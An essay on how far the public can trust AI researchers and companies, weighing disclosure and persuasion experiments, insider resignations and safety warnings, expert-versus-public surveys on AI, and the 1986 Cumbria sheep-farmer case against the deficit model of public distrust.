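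Experiments in other fields suggest that people trust a scientist's work less once they learn that a company paid for it. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) sent doctors summaries of invented drug trials. They randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary named a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or no one as the funder. The 269 doctors who replied could tell rigorous trials from weak ones. But when the summary named a company, they thought the trial less rigorous and had less confidence in the results. The odds that they would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half what they were when the summary named the NIH.

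Doctors discounted drug company trials about as much when the trials were rigorous as when they were sloppy. Some suspicion is reasonable, given the companies' record of hiding bad results, but a doctor who marks down every company trial equally will sometimes ignore a good drug. Unlike these doctors, most people who hear an AI researcher speak can't judge the quality of the work at all, so the researcher's employer may be their only clue.

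Disclosure can also backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When the guessers knew this, they discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the advisers' additional exaggeration. One explanation is that advisers who have disclosed a bias feel free to exaggerate. A company scientist's disclosure statement leaves readers with the same difficulty, since it shows the direction of a possible bias but not its size.

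People are more persuasive when they argue against their own interest. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Walster, Aronson and Abrahams gave students a newspaper interview in which either a criminal or a prosecutor talked about the powers of the courts. The criminal had little influence when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones.

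None of these experiments tested scientists who work on AI, and an AI company's interests are harder to identify than a drug company's. A drug company clearly wants its trials to succeed, but an AI company might gain from reassurance, which calms customers and regulators, or from alarm, which makes its product sound powerful. A suspicious listener can therefore discount a company scientist's statements whether they are reassuring or alarming.

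### Whether the warnings are marketing

Critics of company warnings make two charges. One is that talk of extinction is advertising, because a technology that could end the world must also be worth a lot of money. The other is that companies want regulation that favours them, such as rules that a large company can easily afford but that would ruin a small rival. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the second charge in October 2025 after Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature". 404 Media quoted Sacks as saying that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, complained of "inaccurate claims" and stressed how much the company agreed with the Trump administration on AI policy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Back After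 Criticism From White House Official* (2025). That reply does little to answer the charge, since a company seeking favourable rules would also want to be on good terms with the government.

The suspicion has some basis. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) notes that Anthropic has long presented itself as the responsible AI company. Concern about danger is therefore part of its brand, and the company also had shares to sell that autumn.

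Even so, a motive for saying something is not evidence that it is false. What a motive does is weaken the warning as evidence, and Bayes' rule shows by how much:

odds of danger after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it isn't)

Take a listener who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose that a company would warn of it 90 percent of the time if it were real, and 60 percent of the time if it weren't, because fear sells. The warning multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the listener's estimate rises to about 14 percent. Now suppose that an employee would resign in protest 20 percent of the time if the danger were real and 2 percent of the time if it weren't. This multiplies the odds by 10, and the estimate rises to about 53 percent. I.e. the rarer a false alarm from a given speaker,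 the more that speaker's alarm is worth. (The percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

The same calculation shows why sincerity isn't enough. If an employee would become equally frightened whether or not the danger was real, the two chances are the same, and even an honest resignation should change nobody's mind. It also matters whether several speakers are relying on the same evidence. Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, two other safety researchers at Anthropic, backed Coxon's account soon after he posted it, as did Hubinger. All four had worked at the same company and had probably seen many of the same results, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four people who had investigated separately.

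The marketing explanation is most plausible for company leaders and least plausible for their critics. Hubinger, while still employed by Anthropic, wrote that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and is not clearly on track to get one. A marketing department would be unlikely to say that about its own product weeks before a share sale. Marks, who said he was speaking only for himself, added that the most senior employees are the most worried.

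The warnings began before the share sales. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely and puts the odds of a catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Bengio is a professor and has no AI model to sell. People outside the companies can gain other things, such as attention or donations, but they do not profit when investors think AI is powerful.

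The charge about regulation is harder to dismiss, because a company can believe in a danger and still prefer the rules that hurt its rivals most. One useful check is to ask whom the proposed rules would hurt. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Nolan puts the number at more than 1,300. A slowdown at the frontier would hurt the signatories' own employers most, though it could also protect their lead if newcomers had to slow down too.

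Darren Jones, a former British minister, wrote that governments must act whether the danger from AI is real or AI companies are exaggerating it ahead of their share sales, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He is right that someone needs to check, but how strict the rules should be depends a lot on which of the two is true.

### Two resignations and the companies' answers

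Coxon's warning cost him money, since he left before his Anthropic shares vested. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had done so after years of work and presumably with vested shares.

The sacrifice is less clear-cut than it looks, because Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. He accused both companies of irresponsibility, so those shares might well lose value if the public took him seriously. But anyone who thinks talk of extinction raises the value of AI companies will say he still stands to gain.

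He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that the race would lead companies to do so later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." So he was not exposing hidden wrongdoing, although the Axios headline calls him a whistleblower. Much of his case is a prediction about how companies behave under pressure, which outsiders can assess nearly as well as he can.

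David Robinson resigned from OpenAI a few weeks later. He had spent three and a half years at the company and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough" and called for the kind of rigour found in nuclear plants. His main argument, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), is that OpenAI releases a product, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. This approach, he argues, "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable.

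Robinson was describing a process he had worked in for years, so he meets Hardwig's condition for deference much better than anyone forecasting extinction does. A layperson has good reason to believe him about how OpenAI prepares a launch. Whether its method is too dangerous is a separate question, which engineers in other industries could help answer.

The size of these people's audiences did not match how much they knew. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, with a very similar message, drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million, by Lichtenberg's count. Lichtenberg points out that the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he is more credible than Sharma or Hinton.

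Anthropic answered Coxon by saying that it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and has always been open about the risks. It cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development, and said it would support a lawful and verifiable way for companies to pace their releases together. Even if all of this is true, Hubinger could still be right, because he told the public that the risk from current models is low and that he fears what their successors will become. Good safeguards on today's models are only weak evidence that anyone can control those successors.

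OpenAI said that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. This does not address Robinson's argument, because he had accepted that OpenAI improves its safeguards after each failure. He objected that it waits for a failure before improving them.

Companies' conduct is a better guide to their sincerity than their statements are, but it is often ambiguous. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, contrasted Anthropic's warnings with its decision in February 2026 to abandon one of its safety commitments. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that racing towards AI that improves itself was risky, days after the company had begun training a much more powerful model. Critics can fairly ask why people who believe such things carry on. Marks answers that commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors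 drive them on. That is a believable explanation of sincere people's behaviour, but insincere people would behave the same way, so it does little to show whether they are sincere.

AI companies will soon have to disclose some of these risks to investors. Nolan notes that they must publish a prospectus before selling shares, and that the risks it discloses may include existential ones. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, which makes it more credible than a blog post. Its warnings are still hard to interpret, because lawyers tend to list every conceivable risk to protect the company.

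### Insiders, outsiders and what each can see

The people who know most about the newest AI systems usually have the most to lose by speaking. They may be risking their jobs, shares and friendships, and they cannot reveal everything they know. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was fit to publish. If he is right, even papers by honest researchers could give a misleading picture, because readers never see the ones the company held back.

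A company scientist's silence or departure is hard to interpret. OpenAI lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and several other senior safety staff in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). But people leave jobs for many reasons, so these departures don't show that those who left were alarmed. The people who stay aren't a fair sample of expert opinion either. A researcher who thinks AI development is wrong probably won't join an AI company, while one who thinks it is dangerous but inevitable might join the company that seems most careful.

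Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published in October 2026, urges safety-minded staff to quit. Those who do can speak more freely, and nobody can accuse them of promoting their employer. But their knowledge goes out of date within months. The companies would also be left with the staff who worry least, and the public would have fewer insiders like Hubinger to confirm or deny future claims from people like Coxon. On the other hand, insiders who stay to have influence may persuade themselves that they have more of it than they do. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reported that Coxon and Amodei had both signed the same appeal about AI, so two people can share a fear and still draw opposite conclusions about where to work.

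Outside evaluators are supposed to have an insider's access while staying independent, but the companies decide how much access to give them. City AM cites a *Financial Times* report that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did not get to examine Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. People also move between public bodies and AI companies. Matt Clifford announced that he would step down as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public research funder, after critics objected that his new full-time job at Anthropic might conflict with the role.

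Anthropic gave the evaluator METR unusually deep access to its internal data so that METR could estimate how fast the company's models were improving. METR published the result in November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too.

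That reason may be good, since if AI progress is dangerous, publishing how to speed it up would be reckless. But a company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing, and a reader of the published version cannot tell which is the case. The reader has to trust METR's judgement of evidence that other scientists cannot check. This removes one of the main protections Hardwig describes, which is that colleagues can normally test a biased expert's argument for themselves.

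Readers still have some grounds for trusting METR here. It told them that the evidence had gone missing and how important it was. It also criticised Anthropic, which had given it access, for understating the acceleration in the company's August risk report. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have done either.

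## Where AI researchers and the public agree and differ

In surveys that ask AI researchers and the public similar questions, researchers expect much more good from AI and faster progress. But both groups worry about false information and misused data, and both fear weak regulation more than heavy regulation. People who distrust AI researchers may suspect them of wanting something different from AI than everyone else does, and these surveys only partly support that suspicion.

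### How far apart they are on benefits

The broadest comparison is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Between August and October 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults from a probability panel and 1,013 AI experts in the United States. The experts were authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences, some of which dealt with business, policy or ethics, so not all the experts do technical work on AI. Over the next 20 years, 56 percent of the experts and 17 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States. In the public survey, 51 percent felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 15 percent of the experts.

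The size of the gap depends heavily on the subject. These are the shares who expected a positive effect in each area, from Pew data that Stanford HAI reprints:

| Area | Experts | Public | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | 50 |
| The economy | 69% | 21% | 48 |
| Medical care | 84% | 44% | 40 |
| School education | 61% | 24% | 37 |
| Arts and entertainment | 48% | 20% | 28 |
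| The environment | 36% | 20% | 16 |
| Personal relationships | 22% | 7% | 15 |
| Criminal justice | 32% | 19% | 13 |
| News | 18% | 10% | 8 |
| Elections | 11% | 9% | 2 |

Hardly any AI experts or members of the public think AI will be good for elections. Stanford HAI counts personal relationships as another point of agreement. That is fair in that few people in either group are hopeful about AI's effect on relationships, but experts are three times as likely as the public to be hopeful.

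Some of the gap may reflect differences in how AI will affect each group. Pew also asked respondents whether AI would help or harm them personally. Among the experts, 76 percent expected to benefit and 15 percent expected harm. Among the public, 24 percent expected to benefit, 43 percent expected harm, and a third were unsure. Both groups could be right, since a technology can advance the careers of the people who build it while ruining the careers of others.

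A University College London survey found a similar divide. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers of 4,260 AI researchers around the world, collected in June and July 2024, with a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public. Only 9 percent of the researchers thought that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28 percent of the public. The groups differed even more over whether AI could have a positive impact on people's lives. Fewer than 1 percent of researchers thought it could not, compared with 36 percent of the public.

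Asking people to weigh risks against benefits hides those who see a lot of both. Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) avoided this in *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts* by measuring the two separately. They surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public, and used a statistical method called latent profile analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. O’Donovan and colleagues report the results:

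| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists thinks AI is both very risky and very beneficial. In the London survey, someone with this view could easily have answered that the benefits outweigh the risks, and so looked like an optimist. The 9 percent in that survey therefore can't be read as the share of researchers who think the risks are serious.

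A smaller study, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026), found researchers more pessimistic. It surveyed 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI and 212 members of the public, mostly Europeans, in 2025. Among the practitioners, 46 percent thought AI's present effect on society was negative, compared with 83 percent of the public. The public was again more negative, but the percentages can't be taken as estimates for either group. Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media and a website where people trade survey answers, and 30 percent of their public respondents worked in technology.

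### Shared worries and shared distrust

The two groups are much closer on what could go wrong. In Pew's surveys, 70 percent of experts and 66 percent of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55 percent of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. The London researchers and the British public picked the same three harms most often from a list: disinformation, use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact.

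The main exception is jobs, which worry the public more than AI experts. In Pew's surveys, 56 percent of the public and 25 percent of experts were highly concerned about job losses, and 64 percent of the public and 39 percent of experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years. The public was also more worried that AI would weaken human connection (57 percent, compared with 37 percent of experts).

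The American public and AI experts gave Pew similar answers about the control and regulation of AI. Fifty-five percent of the public and 57 percent of experts wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. About six in ten adults and 56 percent of experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Majorities of both groups also had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively (62 percent of the public and 53 percent of experts) or in companies to develop and use it responsibly (59 percent and 55 percent).

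The experts' confidence in companies varied with where they worked. Sixty percent of those at universities lacked confidence, about the same share as among the public, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies. Two thirds of the London researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for what those systems do.

The evidence is mixed on whether the public and AI researchers differ over requiring companies to get permission before training AI on other people's work. Loakman and Lin found that 90 percent of their public respondents and 64 percent of practitioners opposed training on copyrighted material without consent. In the London survey, however, 47 percent of academic researchers and 43 percent of industry researchers would allow training only with the creator's explicit permission, compared with 37 percent in a British public poll. The British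 figure is lower mainly because a quarter of the public answered "don't know", compared with only 5 percent of researchers. Among people who gave an opinion, about half of the public wanted explicit permission, much the same as the researchers.

AI researchers and the public can make similar forecasts about AI and still disagree about policy. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024 whether AI systems would ever be able to perceive and feel. The median estimate in both groups was a 50 percent chance by 2050. But the public was more likely to agree that developers should never choose to build such systems (41 percent, compared with 17 percent of researchers) and to want governments to regulate them immediately (66 percent, compared with 41 percent of researchers).

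People who make the same forecast can still disagree about which mistake would be worse, and Irzik and Kurtulmus think this kind of difference matters for enhanced trust. Pew's question about regulation in general may hide many such differences, because two people who both want "more regulation" may disagree about the specific rules.

### More worried, but expecting slower progress

Between AI experts and the public, the group that worries more about AI thinks it is advancing more slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a regular panel on the future of AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds, in which 339 experts and about 1,400 members of the American public took part. The experts were computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers. The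 institute asked for forecasts that it could later check and offered prizes for accuracy.

The median forecasts show how far apart the groups were in 2025:

| Forecast | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| US work hours that generative AI will assist, 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| US ride-hailing trips in self-driving vehicles, 2030 | 20% | 12% |
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, 2030 | 75% | 50% |
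| US sales of newly approved drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 15% |
| US adults who use AI for companionship daily, 2040 | 30% | 20% |

(The highlights of Stanford HAI's AI Index put the experts' forecast for work hours at 80 percent. This is a misprint, since both the text of the same chapter and the panel's own paper give 18 percent.)

Murphy and colleagues compared experts and the public on 68 forecasts about the speed of AI progress. The public predicted less progress than the experts in 71 percent of them and more in 21 percent, and the rest showed no clear difference. The two groups' forecasts overlap a lot, though, and many members of the public predict faster progress than the typical expert does. A randomly chosen expert would predict faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58 percent of the time, ignoring ties.

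The worry and the slow forecasts described so far come from different surveys and could reflect different samples, but a later round of the same panel asked about both. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, 57.5 percent of experts and 42.0 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. The median expert expected AI to complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with 80 percent success, by 2030. The public's median was 2037. The same sample of the public was therefore less hopeful about AI than the experts and expected slower progress, although these group figures don't show whether the same individuals held both views. Perhaps the most worried members of the public expect rapid progress, and the rest expect very little.

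Similar shares of experts (68.4 percent) and the public (66.7 percent) thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful personal relationships.

The public's worry about AI seems to depend more on whom it will affect and who is in charge of it than on how capable it becomes. Belief in hype does not easily explain the worry, because people who believed the hype would forecast faster progress than the experts, and the public does not. For example, a person can expect AI to assist with only a tenth of all working hours and still fear that their own hours will be among them.

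Expectations about how fast AI will spread matter for some jobs. Experts expect self-driving vehicles to spread faster than the public does. In Pew Research Center's surveys, 62 percent of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33 percent of the public. The public may be less worried about these jobs because it doubts that self-driving vehicles will work soon. If so, persuading people to accept the experts' forecasts could make them more worried about AI. It could also make warnings about loss of control more believable to them, because these warnings usually assume that AI will soon become much more capable.

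Experts and the public largely agree about the economy as a whole. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compares the forecasts of economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in each group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year, somewhat faster than standard forecasts, and the share of people who work or look for work to fall slightly.

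Experts expected much slower change than the leaders of AI companies did. Dario Amodei suggested in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. The median expert in the 2025 panel expected white-collar employment to grow by 2 percent by 2030. People who hear about AI only from company leaders have therefore heard predictions that most experts did not share.

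The experts were not necessarily right. In 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2030. OpenAI published a solution to the problem on the equations of fluid flow in September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* This alone does not prove the forecast wrong, because events with a 20 percent chance sometimes happen. But according to Stanford HAI, this was one of the few questions on which the public had expected faster progress than the experts.

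There are other signs that experts have expected AI to progress too slowly. In the 2026 round, their median forecast for the longest software task that AI could complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year was 3.4 hours. Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May. Experts also underestimated AI progress in an earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament, which had 38 questions that could be settled by mid-2025. Even so, the experts were substantially more accurate overall than educated members of the public, which is some reason to give their forecasts more weight.

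### A greatest worry is not a probability

Two large surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict each other on existential risk. When the London team asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3 percent named existential risk. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the average probabilities were sizeable (*Thousands of AI authors on the future of AI*, 2025). The 2022 AI Impacts survey, in which the typical answer was 5 percent, belongs to the same series.

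Both results can be true of the same people, because the share of researchers who name a risk as their greatest worry is a very poor guide to how likely researchers think that risk is. If 100 researchers each put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and thought it practically certain that criminals will misuse AI, all 100 might name criminal misuse as their greatest worry. The share most worried about extinction on the London question would then be 0 percent, while the average probability on Grace's question would be 5 percent. If instead 3 of the 100 were certain of extinction and named it as their greatest worry, while the other 97 thought it impossible, the London figure would rise to 3 percent and the average probability would fall to 3 percent.

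People who see a 5 percent chance of extinction may still rank it below fraud or fake news, because few people choose their worries by multiplying the probability of each harm by the number of people it would hurt. That calculation would surely put extinction first, since 5 percent of eight billion people is 400 million. People may instead name something they have already seen happen, or something their own work could help prevent. Some may also distrust their own estimate of an event that has never occurred.

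The 3 percent is also a narrow count. The London team sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories and put 3.4 percent of them under existential risk. Separate categories covered alignment and control (4.0 percent), superintelligent or sentient AI (2.0 percent), unspecified fears about safety (1.6 percent) and human disempowerment (1.0 percent). The five categories together cover at most 12 percent of answers, since an answer could fall into more than one. Not all of these respondents had a catastrophe in mind. But the London team did not count one answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as existential risk, even though it is close to the outcome described in Grace's question.

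No single worry dominated the London answers. Malicious use was the most common, named by only 10.6 percent of researchers, followed by other misuse at 9.9 percent, misinformation at 8.8 percent and the effect on jobs at 7.1 percent. The roughly 93 percent who did not put job losses first may still take the danger to jobs seriously.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that Grace's question treats researchers as though they had privileged knowledge of the future. They also note that the organisation behind the question focuses on existential risk. The panel's misses give the first objection some force, but they are a reason to doubt that the researchers' probabilities are accurate, not that the researchers believe them.

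O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than as a potential superintelligence, but their data make this less clear. In their survey, 51 percent of researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and 24 percent disagreed. The term usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, which many people would hesitate to call normal, but the survey did not define it, so respondents may have understood it quite differently. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. Those who thought it inevitable were also much less likely to name hype.

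### Who answered

The London survey is one of the largest of AI researchers, but most of the people the team invited never answered. The team collected the names of 165,226 people who had written recent AI papers from an online archive and emailed a random sample of 99,516. Of these, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it, and 4,260 of those who finished gave the consent needed for the analysis. The published response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started, while the people whose answers the team analysed were 4.3 percent of those invited.

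Of the 4,260 researchers who responded, 9 percent thought the risks outweigh the benefits. The margin of error would be less than 1 point if the respondents were a random sample, but they chose whether to respond, and those who did not may think differently. If 20 percent of the nonrespondents think the risks outweigh the benefits, the figure for everyone invited would be about 19.5 percent, and the gap with the British public would shrink by more than half. The real figure is unknown and could just as well be lower than 9 percent.

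The comparison with the public also has weaknesses. The public data came from a British survey conducted a year before the survey of researchers, only 11 percent of whom worked in the United Kingdom. The team found no substantial differences between the answers of researchers in Britain and those elsewhere, but it could not correct for the year between the surveys, when many people used a chatbot for the first time. The survey of researchers was only in English, which probably left out many in China. Researchers there made up only 8 percent of the sample.

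Pew had no reliable figures on who works in AI, so it could not weight its expert sample to match the field, and it warns that the results represent only the experts who responded. The sample's makeup matters because answers varied widely between groups. Among the experts, 63 percent of men but 36 percent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. If the sample had included equal numbers of men and women, with the same rates for each, the overall figure would have been about 50 percent instead of 56. Which figure is more useful depends on whether we want to know what the field thinks now or what it might think if more women worked in it. Even 50 percent is nearly three times the public's 17 percent, so the makeup of the sample cannot explain the whole gap.

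The forecasting panel is the only one of these studies that could compare its participants with the experts it had invited. Ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded work on existential risk, were twice as common among participants (28 percent) as among those invited (14 percent). Staff of the top AI companies were underrepresented, at 8 percent of participants and 18 percent of those invited. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both differences, and the main results barely changed. That is reassuring, but the weighting assumes that company staff who took part think like those who didn't.

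The panel's members of the public are unusual too. Most had taken part in the institute's earlier online studies, and the institute chose them for being especially engaged. This may be why 42 percent of the panel's public members expected AI to benefit the country, compared with only 17 percent of Pew's respondents. The two figures are not evidence that Americans became more optimistic about AI between 2024 and 2026.

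People on the panel who worked in industry did not predict noticeably faster AI progress than academics did. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, and only 7.8 percent of the comparisons showed a significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5 percent. Each group had only 68 to 119 members, so the panel could have missed a modest difference. Even if some company leaders exaggerate how fast AI is advancing, this result does not support the suspicion that their staff generally do.

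### What the newer surveys add

Most of this evidence is old by the field's standards. Grace and colleagues ran their survey in 2023, and Pew, the London team, and Dreksler and colleagues ran theirs in 2024. Bao and colleagues published in 2025. None of these surveys can show what researchers think after the advances of 2026 and that autumn's public warnings from inside AI companies.

The forecasting panel's April and May 2026 round repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040. On the scale used, 7 stands for a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, 8 for a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 for a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the gap grew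 slightly in nine months because the experts had revised their expectations and the public mostly had not.

A survey from the autumn suggests that many AI researchers have also become uneasy about the pace of AI development. More than half of those who took part wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). If they are typical of the field, politicians who propose a slowdown could no longer be accused of ignoring AI experts. But the 2024 surveys used different questions and samples, so it is unclear how many researchers have changed their minds. Researchers who already wanted a slowdown may also have been more likely to respond to a survey about it.

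## Whether public distrust comes from ignorance

Scientists have long suspected that people distrust new technologies because they don't understand them. This view, known as the deficit model, implies that teaching people about a science would restore their trust in it. If the model is right, people who know more should trust more, and people's trust should increase after they learn something.

Informed people may trust a science more even if knowledge doesn't cause trust. Trust may lead to knowledge, because people who already like a science choose to read about it. Or education may bring both more knowledge and a better job, and the job may be what makes people welcome new technology. So a survey in which informed people are more trusting gives the deficit model only modest support, while one in which they are less trusting counts against it more heavily.

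The best-known case against the model that attributes public distrust to ignorance is from 1986. It involves sheep farmers who knew their animals well but knew little about radioactivity.

### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of northern and western Britain. The government said there was no risk to health. Its agriculture ministry then found lamb from Cumbria, in north-west England, with 1,500 becquerels (a unit of radioactivity) of caesium per kilogram, above the limit of 1,000. On 20 June the ministry banned moving or slaughtering sheep in the affected areas for three weeks. More than 4 million sheep on about 9,000 British farms came under restrictions, according to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026).

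Three weeks was a sensible estimate if one accepted the scientists' assumptions. Lambs excrete caesium quickly, and the level in their bodies halves about every 12 days. If a lamb takes in no more, the level after t days is:

starting level × 2^(−t/12)

A lamb that started at 1,500 would drop below the limit in about a week and reach roughly 450 in three if it took in no more caesium. But the lambs kept taking it in from the grass. Scientists had studied caesium in lowland clay soils, which bind it so tightly that grass can't absorb it. In the acid, peaty soil of the hills, caesium stays mobile, so the grass kept absorbing it.

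The government took some time to see this. On 3 July it extended the restrictions on part of Cumbria by three weeks. Hansard (1986), the record of Parliament, shows that ministers were still waiting for samples to confirm "the expected fall in radiocaesium levels". Three weeks later they made the ban indefinite. The last restrictions ended in 2012.

In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), the sociologist Brian Wynne reported what hill farmers had told interviewers about the scientists. Many farmers had lost money by taking the scientists' advice. The scientists kept telling them to hold on to their lambs because the contamination would soon fall, but it didn't, and farmers who waited sold too late to get compensation. Some of the advice showed that the experts knew little about hill farming. They suggested keeping lambs on the cleaner grass in the valleys, but hill farms have so little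 of it that one farmer said it would "be reduced to a desert in days". One official mentioned straw as feed, which made the farmers wonder what else the experts didn't know.

The scientists also tested bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, by spreading different amounts on fenced plots of hillside and checking the sheep inside. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open fells would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reasons the farmers had given.

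Many farmers came to doubt that the caesium was from Chernobyl. The worst area lay close to the Sellafield nuclear complex, where a reactor fire in 1957 had spread caesium over much the same hills, and the authorities had kept much about that fire secret. Scientists answered that the ratio of two radioactive forms of caesium on the hills ruled out Sellafield as the source. That ratio is about ten to one in a typical Sellafield sample and two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl. They later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including the 1957 fire and nuclear weapons tests. When farmers asked for measurements taken on the high fells before 1986, the ministry sent them documents that contained none.

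The farmers couldn't check the radiochemistry, but they could check whether the predictions came true, whom the scientists worked for, and whether the scientists listened to people who knew the land and admitted their mistakes. These are all among Wynne's seven criteria by which laypeople judge science, and they provide evidence about the expert, which Hardwig thinks a layperson has to rely on. By these criteria, farmers who distrusted the ministry's scientists in the autumn of 1986 had better reasons than farmers who believed them. An accurate course on the behaviour of caesium would not have increased the farmers' trust, because it would have shown them another of the scientists' mistakes.

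The farmers did come to trust some scientists. Nisbet, a radiation protection specialist, describes how researchers from the nearby Institute of Terrestrial Ecology gained a reputation for plain speaking, partly because they were open about what they didn't know. Farmers also helped the monitoring teams and discussed the results with them. In 1989 inspectors tested more than 11,000 carcasses at slaughterhouses and found none above the limit, which gave farmers confidence in the tests on live animals. Information did build trust, at least when it came from people the farmers had reason to believe, but their distrust of central government never went away.

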